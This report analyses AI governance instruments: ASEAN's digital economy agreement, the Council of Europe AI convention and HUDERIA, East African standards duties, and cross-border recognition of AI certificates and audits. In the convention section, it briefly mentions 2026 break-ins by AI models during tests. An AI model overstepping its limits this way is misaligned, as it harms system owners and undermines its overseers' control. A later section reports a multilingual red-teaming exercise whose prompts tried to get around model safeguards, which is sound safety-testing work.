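Companies can ignore ASEAN's AI guides without breaking any rule. In November 2026, ASEAN's member governments signed a legally binding treaty on the digital economy that also covers AI. How much a treaty changes for a company depends on the verbs in its text, its exceptions, and the remedies available for a breach.

A treaty's verbs matter because a binding duty can still require very little. Suppose a treaty provided that governments "shall require" developers to test high-risk AI before selling it. A government without such a rule would be in breach, and its developers would soon face a new law. If governments only "shall endeavour to promote" testing, a few seminars for developers might be enough. If they "shall cooperate" on testing, officials could comply by attending meetings, and companies might see no change.

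Exceptions can exclude the most sensitive uses of AI from a treaty, such as those by the police or intelligence services. Some treaties are enforced by a court that can rule against a government, and a few let individuals bring the case. Most rely on other governments to complain, which they seldom do when their own record is no better.

### ASEAN's digital economy agreement

ASEAN's 11 members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). The agreement is due to enter into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing, and will replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

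The AI provisions appear to be among the weakest. The negotiating mandate, ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), called for ways for regulators to cooperate on standards and regulations in emerging topics such as AI, but not for common AI rules. When the talks ended in May 2026, ASEAN's official statement (2026) mentioned AI only as an example of an emerging technology. Before the text was final, JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, expected the provisions on AI and source code to set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice but to "lack binding obligations".

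Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, gave a similar account in September. He said AI agreements among ASEAN members usually come under economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers, and that governments will negotiate specific AI programmes once DEFA takes effect (SunStar, *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing*, 2026). This suggests that the AI provisions authorise future work but leave most of its content open.

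None of these accounts quotes the AI article, so it is unclear whether it uses "shall" or "shall endeavour", or whether it refers to ISO standards or the OECD's principles. The wording may resemble that of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore signed with Chile and New Zealand in 2020. Under that agreement, the parties "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for AI and to take internationally recognised principles into account. If ASEAN used similar wording, a member could comply by encouraging companies to read existing guides.

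Other parts of DEFA are firmer. According to *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, the agreement bans import duties on digital transmissions. A breach would be easy to see because a government either charges such a duty or does not. ASEAN still accommodated Indonesia, which kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports.

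### How a digital trade pact could limit AI rules

DEFA's firmer provisions, which cover the protection of source code and limits on rules that require companies to store data in the country, could affect AI more than its AI article does. Before the signing, unions and digital rights groups warned that such provisions could weaken governments' power to regulate AI and complained that they had no text to check, according to Biometric Update's *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact*.

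Some trade agreements forbid governments to demand source code as a condition of sale. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact that includes Singapore and Vietnam, has such a clause for mass-market software. If DEFA contained a broad version without an exception for inspections, Singapore could object when Vietnamese inspectors asked to check the code of a Singaporean company's loan-scoring software for discrimination. The inspectors might then have to rely on test results and documentation, which would often be enough, since an AI model's code reveals little about how it treats applicants.

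The critics' fear may be exaggerated. DEFA allows exceptions to its rules on data flows for privacy, commercial confidentiality and national security, according to Biometric Update's *ASEAN digital economy pact puts cross-border identity on the agenda*. techUK expects a ban only on "unnecessary" rules about where companies store data. A government could probably defend an AI safety rule under exceptions like these if it treated local and foreign suppliers alike, but the outcome would depend on who decides what is unnecessary.

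ASEAN has a procedure for disputes about its economic agreements, with panels and an appeal stage modelled on the WTO's, but members appear never to have used it. It is unclear whether the procedure covers DEFA's AI provisions. There is a precedent for excluding them in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 trade agreement signed by all ten countries then in ASEAN, which exempts its chapter on electronic commerce from dispute settlement. Even if the procedure does cover DEFA's AI provisions, a panel could do little to enforce a promise to cooperate.

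### Joining at different speeds

DEFA lets some members start a project while others join later, an arrangement ASEAN calls "ASEAN minus X". For example, countries that are ready could let data flow between them in a particular sector, with safeguards for privacy and national security. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the arrangement would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member.

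Banking regulators in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could use the same flexibility to agree on one set of documents for loan-scoring AI, and Laos could join once it had staff to review them. A bank would find this more useful than another text acceptable to all 11 members, but it would have to track which countries had joined. ASEAN's charter also requires consensus before members use this flexibility for economic commitments, so a country that stays out of a project still has some say over whether it begins.

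DEFA may also take effect later than planned for some members. The Philippines has to ratify it, a trade official told BusinessWorld before the signing, and the 2019 agreement that DEFA replaces took almost three years to come into force. Ying Wang, a technology lawyer quoted in The Business Times' *What is Asean’s Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* (2026), calls DEFA "a compass rather than a switch" in the near term. Governments may have to change their own laws and practices even after it comes into force, so businesses should expect gradual effects.

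Funding may influence governments more than the threat of a dispute. The Asian Development Bank will pledge up to US$5 billion by 2030 to help members carry out DEFA, according to The Business Times' *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*. Some members need this help. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* notes that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar lack data regulation, which may restrict the use of data for AI.

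### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, is separate from the EU, and runs the European Court of Human Rights. The treaty builds on an international framework, since its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

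Countries outside Europe can join too. The signatories include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU but has no separate entries for France or Germany, but under EU law, agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states.

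A state that signs a treaty becomes a full party only on ratifying it. The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that in September the EU was still the only one to have ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more parties have to ratify, and at least three of them must be members.

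The convention is not in force because it still needs four of the five required ratifications. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Even if the remaining four had all come in late September 2026, it would not have taken effect before January 2027. If EU countries leave ratification to the EU, the three Council of Europe member states that must ratify will have to come from the other 19, such as the United Kingdom, Iceland or Albania.

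Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet decided whether to ratify it must not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty might stop a government from setting up an AI system designed to suppress votes, but it doesn't require the government to pass any AI law.

Portfolio reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments express support for AI rules based on human rights. Signing improves their reputation somewhat, and they can put off the burdens of a binding treaty. The description fits the convention's first two years well, though a few ratifications would change that.

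### Public bodies, companies and the choice of means

Once in force, the convention will require parties to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on behalf of those authorities. For other private actors, parties must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. Each party declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's own principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later.

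The choice was a compromise. The United States and some other negotiators wanted a treaty mainly about governments' own use of AI, while the EU already had the AI Act, which covers companies. The EU relies on the AI Act and its other laws to apply the convention to the private sector, so a company that sells hiring software in Europe should notice little change when the convention takes effect.

In Japan, the difference could be larger. Suppose Japan ratified and chose "other appropriate measures", and a Tokyo ward office and a private employer used the same software to rank job applicants. The ward office would have to follow the convention's principles, including transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, and Japan would have to provide an accessible and effective remedy to people whose rights the office violated. For the employer, the government might rely on existing employment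 law and voluntary guidance. Other parties could argue that this was too little, but the word "appropriate" would give Japan a lot of discretion.

Other verbs and exceptions loosen the duties further. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI risks, so a state whose laws already do this can keep them. They must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, which must still respect international law. Research and development is mostly outside its scope until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

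This last exception limits the convention's value for frontier safety. The break-ins by AI models in 2026, for example, happened during tests. The convention might cover such a test because of its effect on people's rights, but no party would have a clear duty to require the safeguards that could have prevented the break-in.

### Who checks on governments

Each party must name a body to oversee compliance at home and report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have ratified the convention. The Conference can discuss how to interpret it, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions.

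Portfolio suggests that governments may be cautious about ratifying partly because the conference would begin to develop shared expectations of what the vague duties mean. Another reason it gives is that ratification can require a vote in parliament, legal checks or new laws. Both explanations are plausible, though the second probably matters more in small countries with few officials.

A rejected job applicant could not complain to the AI treaty's conference. In a Council of Europe member state, the applicant could eventually take a public employer to the European Court of Human Rights for discrimination, but the claim would have to rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights. The court sometimes refers to other Council of Europe texts when it interprets that convention, so the AI treaty might influence a judgment without giving anyone a new right to sue.

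### HUDERIA, a voluntary method under a binding treaty

The convention requires parties to have measures for assessing AI's risks but prescribes no method. In November 2024, the committee that negotiated it adopted a separate four-part method, HUDERIA, for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The first step is to analyse the context. A city that wants to rank job applicants with software would look for risk factors in the software's purpose, design and use, and ask whether AI is a suitable tool. It would then consult people the software could affect, such as disabled applicants. Next, it would rate each possible harm by its severity, reversibility and likelihood, and by the number of people affected. Finally, it would plan how to avoid or reduce the harms and how to give redress for those that remain. It would repeat the work as the software or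 its use changed.

HUDERIA defines risk by harm to people, like the AI Act and unlike ISO/IEC 42001. But it is less suitable for audits than the ISO standard because two careful assessors could consult different groups and rate the same harm differently.

HUDERIA is not legally binding. A government can use it, adapt it or choose another method, as long as it meets the convention's duties on risk. Following HUDERIA does not create a presumption of conformity, whereas following a cited standard can under EU law. Using it would give a ministry good evidence that it had taken the risks seriously, but the conference could still find the country's measures inadequate.

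Private companies can also use HUDERIA, but the convention does not oblige them to. A national law or public contract could make it compulsory in one country without the Council of Europe changing the text.

### East Africa's duty to adopt regional standards

The East African Community (EAC) places a stronger duty on its member states, which are Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. In 2006 the EAC's legislative assembly passed the Standardisation, Quality Assurance, Metrology and Testing Act, which is Community law under the founding treaty.

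National standards bodies draft an East African Standard together, and the East African Community's Council of Ministers declares it. Each state then has six months to adopt the text as a national standard "without deviation" and withdraw any national standard with a similar scope. This duty resembles the one in CEN's rules, but it falls on governments. The Community's founding treaty also gives Community law precedence over national law on matters concerning the treaty.

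Another member state or the Community's secretary-general can take a government that fails to adopt a standard to the East African Court of Justice. Any person or company resident in the Community can also bring a case, generally within two months of the breach or of learning about it. Companies have used this right in trade disputes. In 2019 the court ruled for British American Tobacco's Ugandan subsidiary, which had challenged a higher Ugandan tax on cigarettes from Kenya. ASEAN's agreement and the Council of Europe's convention give companies no comparable right.

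In practice, governments have often adopted standards late, and some have adopted far more than others. Congo and Somalia, which joined in 2022 and 2024, still have many to adopt. The court can declare a delay unlawful, but it depends on governments to carry out its rulings, and few companies will sue a regulator whose approval they need.

Adopting a common standard does not guarantee trade either. In March 2021, Kenya stopped importing maize from Uganda and Tanzania because of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. The countries already shared a maize standard that limited aflatoxin, but they disagreed about whether the maize met it. Kenya lifted the ban within days but required importers to show certificates that their maize was within the limit.

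East African Standards deal mostly with goods such as food, building materials and cosmetics, and none appears to cover AI. Kenya's standards bureau drafted its own code of practice for AI applications in 2024. If the Council declared ISO/IEC 42001 an East African Standard, all eight states would have to adopt it within six months, and Kenya would have to withdraw any national standard on the same subject. Companies could still ignore the standard unless a government made it compulsory, for example in a regulation or in public contracts.

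The East African duty is precise because states must adopt a finished text. The Council of Europe's convention commits governments to a result, the protection of rights, which is harder to define and check. A duty to adopt an AI standard is only as useful as the standard itself, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no required level of safety.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Key verb | Monitoring | Remedy for a breach |
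|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN's digital economy agreement (due in force May 2027) | Member governments | On AI, apparently to cooperate; firmer duties on digital trade | Officials and economic ministers | Talks between governments; unclear whether ASEAN's dispute procedure covers AI |
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Governments that ratify, and the EU | "Shall adopt or maintain" measures | Reports to the Conference of the Parties; national oversight bodies | Negotiation between parties; national remedies for people whose rights are violated |
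| HUDERIA | Nobody | May use or adapt | None | None |
| East African standards act (in force) | Member states | "Shall" adopt within six months, without deviation | Council of Ministers and secretariat | East African Court of Justice, open to states, the secretary-general and residents |

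## How certificates and test results are recognised across borders

Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania shared a maize standard in 2021 but disagreed about whether particular shipments met it. AI suppliers face a similar problem. A German customer who distrusts an audit carried out in Singapore can ask the supplier for another one, even if both audits apply the same standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

A mutual recognition agreement between governments is the strongest way to avoid a second audit, because it obliges each side to accept the other's certificates as proof that a product meets its own law. Arrangements among accreditors, the organisations that check certifiers, are weaker because they bind the accreditors but not governments or customers. Shared tests allow people in one country to interpret results from another, but nobody has to act on those results. A crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements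 of one framework to those of another, only helps a company reuse its documents. No mutual recognition agreement appears to cover AI rules yet, so suppliers depend on the other three.

### Agreements between governments

Under a typical mutual recognition agreement, each government names the assessors it considers competent and the other accepts their certificates, but both keep their own rules. For example, under the EU's agreement with Japan, a Japanese assessor can certify that radio equipment meets European requirements. The manufacturer saves the cost of an assessment in Europe but still has to design the product to European rules.

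ASEAN has had an agreement like this for electrical and electronic equipment since 2002. Its members list competent laboratories and certifiers, a joint committee oversees the list, and the other members accept the reports and certificates those bodies issue. A kettle that passes its safety tests at a listed Malaysian laboratory should not need to repeat them in Thailand, though the importer may still have to register it there.

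Recognising foreign certificates works well for kettles because international standards specify how much current may leak from an appliance and how to measure it, so two competent laboratories should get much the same result. Hiring tools have no agreed limit on error rates, so a government that accepted foreign certificates for them would be trusting the assessor's judgement about fairness as well as its measurements.

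WTO law encourages governments to recognise foreign assessments but requires little of them. Under Article 6 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must accept foreign assessments "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. They must also treat accreditation as an indication that an assessor is competent. A government that doubts a foreign AI audit can easily say it is not satisfied, and it is hard to prove the government wrong because there are few agreed methods of AI testing.

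Agreements can also lapse in practice when the law changes. The EU and Switzerland recognised each other's assessments of medical devices for years. When new EU device rules took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update the agreement because of a wider dispute over its relations with Switzerland. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU. An agreement on AI would face the same risk, and AI rules have changed more often than medical device rules. The EU amended its AI Act only two years after adopting it.

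### Assessors outside the EU

Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has concluded an agreement with their country. The assessors must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements cover matters such as independence, expertise, confidentiality and liability insurance.

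A recital of the Act encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements, but none that covers the Act appears to exist. Until one does, a Singaporean assessor cannot approve a face-recognition system for the European market. It could set up a company in an EU country and apply for designation there. It could also work as a subcontractor for a notified body, which may hire others for specific tasks if the AI provider agrees but remains responsible for the result.

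Article 39 matters only where the Act requires an outside assessor. Providers of hiring software, for example, assess their own systems, so they can sell them in Germany without a recognition agreement.

### From an audit to an accredited certificate

Accreditors have built their own system of recognition, which starts with the rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, partly to stop certifiers from auditing their own advice. Under the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), which India's accreditor, NABCB, uses to examine certifiers, a certifier may teach public courses on AI management if it gives only generic, publicly available information. This exemption does not cover in-house courses for a client. The certifier may also visit a client before the audit, but only to settle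 the audit's scope and judge whether the client is ready.

Singapore's accreditor began by assessing certifiers against the final draft of the standard, according to SAC's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. Britain's national accreditor has finished its pilot and now handles applications routinely, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. In November 2025, European accreditors made ISO/IEC 42006 mandatory for assessing certifiers of AI management systems, as European Accreditation's *GA59 Adopted Resolutions* (2025) reports.

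Accreditation matters because anyone can sell AI audits. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) described firms racing to advertise them and fears of a "wild west". An unaccredited firm may have done careful work before issuing a certificate, but a foreign customer has no simple way to tell.

Accreditors in turn check each other through six regional groups, which cover Africa, southern Africa, the Arab region, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe. A team from other accreditors examines whether a member meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. According to APAC, the Asia-Pacific group, 63 of its 70 members have passed this check and joined its recognition arrangement. The group re-evaluates them at least every four years.

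A member that has joined must treat the other members' accreditations as equivalent to its own, within the fields for which its peers have approved it. Its only other duty is to recommend that users in its own economy accept the resulting certificates. Vietnam's accreditor could advise a bank in Hanoi to accept a Singaporean certificate, but it could not require the bank to do so.

The EU gives this system more legal force. A 2008 regulation requires national authorities to recognise accreditors in other member states if those accreditors have passed peer evaluation, and to accept certificates from the certifiers they accredit. If a company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a Dutch-accredited certifier, a German authority therefore has to accept that the company meets that standard, but not that its software meets the AI Act. The European Commission can cite standards for accreditors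 as well as for products, and according to its records it adopted a new decision on standards for accreditors in February 2026.

### The global arrangement and AI

Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) connected the regional groups for certification, and its counterpart ILAC did the same for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) explains that the regional groups still run the peer evaluations and that existing accreditations remain valid.

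The change of organisation may confuse buyers. According to DAkkS, the German accreditor, the new organisation did not plan to launch its own mark before its assembly in Panama in October 2026. Accredited certifiers can keep using the old marks until about January 2029, so an old mark on a new certificate is not a sign of fraud, even though the organisation it belongs to has stopped operating.

IAF's *Scopes*, an archived list, includes a main scope for management system certification in general but no sub-scope for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Under the main scope, certificates are "equally reliable" because all certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under a sub-scope, such as the one for ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, certificates are "equivalent" because the certified companies also meet the same standard.

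AI management systems had no sub-scope of their own when the new arrangement began, as the accreditors' last decisions under the old system had not added one. IAF's *GA Resolutions* records that the old arrangement had grown to include management systems for preventing bribery and for legal compliance, but not for AI. Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) then accepted accreditors into the new arrangement for the scopes published on 31 December 2025. Global ACI may have added an AI sub-scope since, but there is no clear public sign that it has.

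The Asia-Pacific group is ahead because its arrangement already lists AI management systems. European accreditors have taken a preparatory step by endorsing ISO/IEC 42006 as the "appropriate level 4 standard", according to European Accreditation's *Highlights of the 59th General Assembly*. The equivalent rules for information security certifiers are also at level 4 in the global scheme. The remaining steps may still take years. The anti-bribery standard dates from 2016, but IAF's members noted its addition to the arrangement only in October 2025.

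Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers governments and buyers a model clause that requires certificates from certifiers whose accreditor has signed the global arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". If a public buyer copied that clause into a tender for AI software, a strict reading might exclude every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because of the missing sub-scope. The buyer probably wants something simpler, such as a certificate from a certifier that its accreditor has assessed against ISO/IEC 42006.

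Certifiers seem to find that one accreditation is not always enough. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the US accreditor ANAB as well as from the British and Dutch accreditors. One would be enough if every customer accepted every accreditation. Marketing is surely part of the reason, but the Dutch accreditation also has a legal status in the EU that the British one lost when the United Kingdom left.

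### Regions without accredited certifiers

Accreditors in the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, France, India and Singapore have programmes for ISO/IEC 42001. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier, MHM Advisory, in 2025. No accreditor in Africa or Latin America appears to have announced a comparable programme, though one could exist without much publicity.

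African accreditors are still extending their recognition for older standards. The African regional group and the national accreditors of Kenya and South Africa gained recognition for information security management in the year to October 2025, according to IAF's resolutions. Nigeria's accreditor joined the global arrangement in the same year, for standards on quality, the environment, food safety and workplace safety. Information security is the closest field to AI management, and ISO and IEC first published its standard in 2005. If AI followed the same path, African companies would have to wait a long time for local accreditors recognised for AI management.

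Companies in these regions can still get a certificate because certifiers accredited elsewhere work across borders. BSI, for example, announced its British accreditation in the South African press. But a foreign auditor is likely to cost more and may know little about local languages or law. The new centre in Eswatini plans to train African auditors.

### What an accepted certificate proves

Even if every country accepted a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it would prove only that the company's management system met that standard on the dates of the audits. It would not show that the company complied with the law or that its software worked.

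This is partly because, as Sartoretto notes, the auditor examines the company's management rather than a single tool. An auditor might confirm that the maker of a hiring tool has a procedure for testing for bias, read the records of a few tests and interview the staff, but would not usually run the tool on a thousand job applications.

The law can also require things that the standard leaves out. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. Following the standard also gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. Countries may also differ on whether a tool is high-risk, so the same certificate can accompany very different legal duties.

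Faveri and colleagues nevertheless recommend that international organisations make certification and assurance the common link between different AI rules. This is a reasonable aim for rules about how a company is organised, such as who is responsible for risk. Before certifying how AI systems behave, certifiers would need tests whose results other countries trust.

### Shared tests

National AI safety institutes have begun developing such tests together. Their network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since changed its name. Its members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

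In one exercise led by Singapore, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did how often the AI grader agreed with the human reviewers. A good score in English is therefore weak evidence that a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili, and so is a good score in Kiswahili if only an AI model did the grading.

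A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The members concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models. This is sensible at this stage, because two institutes can reach different results for the same agent if they set different limits on the number of attempts it may make.

None of this creates legal recognition. No member has promised to accept another's results, and a developer cannot use a good result from Singapore to avoid a test in Europe. But the exercises remove one reason for refusing foreign results, because institutes that have run the same test together know how the others work.

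Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI* reports a more ambitious plan for an international testing standard. The standard could specify how to choose prompts, how many times to repeat them and when a person must check the grading. Laboratories could then gain accreditation for the method, as they do for electrical tests, and the accreditors' arrangements could cover their results. But the standard would probably not set a passing score, since governments would want to decide that themselves. It is also still a proposal that countries would have to agree on through the usual international process.

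Wasi and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a supplier would attach a machine-readable file, or "manifest", to each AI system. The file would report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for particular groups, along with energy use and the origins of the training data. German and Kenyan officials could reach different decisions from the same figures, so the two countries would not need a common threshold. Wasi and colleagues cite the precedent of software component lists, which spread through US government purchasing rules without a treaty. The weakness is that the supplier fills in the file, so a customer in Nairobi would have to trust the supplier's figures unless an independent laboratory checked them.

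### ASEAN's reported safety seal

Southeast Asia may soon go much further, according to one report. In *ASEAN’s New AI and Data Frameworks Push Connectivity to Intelligence*, Tan (2026) wrote in February that ASEAN's working group on AI had developed a Regional AI Testing and Benchmarking Framework, which would let companies use "a single safety seal across the bloc". This would be the first regional system of mutual recognition for AI.

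The official record does not support so strong a claim. ASEAN appears to have published neither rules for awarding a seal nor any commitment by its members to accept one. Its AI guides are voluntary, and the working group's published tasks do not include certifying products. Tan's article also prematurely describes the ASEAN AI Safety Network as officially established. The working group may well be preparing common tests, but the seal is best treated as unconfirmed.

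For an AI seal to be recognised across ASEAN, members would have to agree on the tests, list the laboratories competent to run them and accept one another's reports, as in their 2002 agreement on electrical equipment. Vietnam, for example, would have to accept a foreign laboratory's report under its AI law, which may require certification for some high-risk systems. Governments could commit to this in an agreement on AI or through a project under ASEAN's new digital economy agreement, and a few could begin without the others. If ASEAN published only a set of common tests, companies could cite their results to customers but would not gain the right to sell in any country.

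### Crosswalks

Crosswalks are easier to set up because neither side has to trust the other's assessors. Singapore has made them for AI Verify, the testing framework and software toolkit its government launched in 2022. AI Verify combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of a system's fairness, robustness and explainability. The company runs the tests itself, and there is no pass mark.

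Singapore and the US standards agency NIST published a crosswalk in October 2023 that maps AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The US framework is voluntary and groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A second crosswalk maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001. A Singaporean company that has answered AI Verify's questions can use the crosswalks to find which parts of the other two frameworks its answers help with, and reuse its documents there.

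NIST's website also has a crosswalk from its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, but the matches can be loose. The framework recommends that organisations understand, manage and document the legal requirements that involve AI. NIST matches this to four parts of the ISO standard: understanding the organisation's context, setting AI objectives, having an AI policy and reviewing that policy. A company could satisfy an auditor on all four and still overlook a Kenyan law on automated decisions. The next recommendation, on building trustworthy AI into company policy, is matched to seven parts of the ISO standard, including one on suppliers.

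A crosswalk shows that two texts cover the same subject, but not that they are equally demanding. Relying on one as proof of compliance is therefore risky, and regulators have no duty to accept it. Crosswalks are most useful to small companies, which can use them to find gaps before paying for an audit.

### One hiring tool in three countries

Suppose a Singaporean company sells software that ranks job applicants and wants customers in Germany, Vietnam and Kenya. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier accredited by SAC, Singapore's accreditation body. SAC is a full member of Global ACI, so the certificate has about as much international backing as an AI certificate can have.

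| Country | What the certificate is good for | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Reassuring customers; supplying records for about half of a quality system under EN 18286 | From December 2027: add the missing quality procedures, document and assess the tool under the AI Act, appoint a representative in the EU and apply the CE mark |
| Vietnam | Reassuring customers; possibly supporting evidence for officials | Find out whether the law treats the tool as high-risk; if so, keep a contact point, meet its documentation and monitoring rules, and obtain certification if Vietnam requires it |
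| Kenya | Reassuring customers, who may have little else to go on | Comply with data protection law; agree tests and incident reports with each customer |

The standard itself poses no problem in Germany, because Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. A cautious customer might still ask why the certificate has no European accreditation. The EU's 2008 regulation does not oblige German authorities to recognise a Singaporean accreditor, and the global arrangement had no sub-scope for AI when it began. The company could ask its certifier to get a second accreditation, or choose a certifier that already has several.

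The company has more work to do for the AI Act than for the customer. It has to do its own assessment of the tool and be ready to defend the result to the authorities. Its records for ISO/IEC 42001 will help with the organisational clauses of EN 18286, but it has to write new procedures for dealing with European authorities and reporting serious incidents to them. German employers may also need their works council's agreement before they use the tool to select staff.

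Vietnam is closer to Singapore, and both accreditors belong to the Asia-Pacific group. But Vietnam's accreditor must recognise Singapore's certificates only in the fields for which Vietnam's accreditor is itself approved. Its recent extensions cover information security and greenhouse gas reports, with no sign yet that they include AI. Even full recognition between the accreditors would not bind the officials who apply Vietnam's AI law. If those officials put hiring tools on the list of systems that need certification before use, the company would probably need a new assessment.

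The certificate may have the most influence in Kenya, because the country appears to have no comprehensive AI law in force. An employer in Nairobi could treat it as the main evidence that the supplier is competent. The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, so the employer should keep a recruiter involved. The company may have to register with the data protection commissioner. Kenya's membership in the institutes' testing network does not exempt the company from any requirement.

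The company should repeat its bias tests for all three countries, regardless of what the law requires. A tool trained on Singaporean applications may misjudge German apprenticeships, Vietnamese universities or Kenyan secondary school certificates. No certificate or crosswalk can replace those tests, but the company can reuse its method and software and pay only for new data and local reviewers.

If the company later replaces the model inside the tool, the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will normally remain valid because the management system has not changed. But the test results for all three countries will be out of date. In Germany, a significant change can also require a new assessment under the Act. In Kenya, the employer may never learn of the change unless the contract requires the company to report it.

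## How voluntary standards come to constrain firms

A Singaporean company can sell its hiring tool in Kenya without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but an employer in Nairobi can refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't have one. Buyers, insurers, regulators and courts attach consequences to standards and codes that no law makes compulsory. European law does this formally by citing standards and backing its code of practice with statutory duties. Elsewhere the pressure comes from purchasing rules, contracts and the threat of lawsuits, and a company with enough bargaining power can often avoid it.

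### Public buyers

Governments can demand things of their suppliers that they don't demand of every company. Software component lists, which Wasi and colleagues take as a model for AI, spread this way. In May 2021, after hackers entered several US agencies through a supplier's software, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028. The order and later purchasing rules pushed suppliers to provide the lists. A supplier that has written its list for one customer has little reason to withhold it from others. Congress later made the lists compulsory for internet-connected medical devices, whose makers have had to give them to the US Food and Drug Administration since 2023.

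Mauritius hopes to use purchasing in a similar way for AI. In April 2026 it introduced its FAIR guidelines, named after fairness, accountability, inclusiveness and integrity. They call for representative local data, bias tests in sectors such as finance, and an identifiable party responsible for each system's decisions. Under the guidelines, foreign providers should also appoint a local representative. The guidelines are not binding and carry no fines, but the government expects them to shape purchasing standards, sector rules and eventually legislation, according to the African technology news site TechCabal.

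TechCabal also describes the guidelines as "a baseline requirement, not optional guidance", although they carry no penalties. They could be required for some companies and optional for others. A foreign company that sells fraud-detection software to the tax authority might have to accept the guidelines in its contract, while one that sells the same software to a private lender could ignore them.

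Purchasing rules affect only companies that want the government's business. Mauritius has 1.26 million people and an economy of about $15 billion, so a large developer could decide that a separate bias audit would cost more than the sale is worth. A government can also drop a purchasing rule as quickly as it adopted it, usually without a vote in parliament.

South Africa's draft national AI policy, published in the Government Gazette in 2026, names ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as practices to align with, according to a column in the Sunday Times. It also proposes fines of about $530,000 or up to ten years in prison for serious ethical breaches, TechCabal reports. The government appears not to have adopted a final version, so companies have no duty to follow the standard or the framework. Even if it adopted one, the penalties would need an act of parliament.

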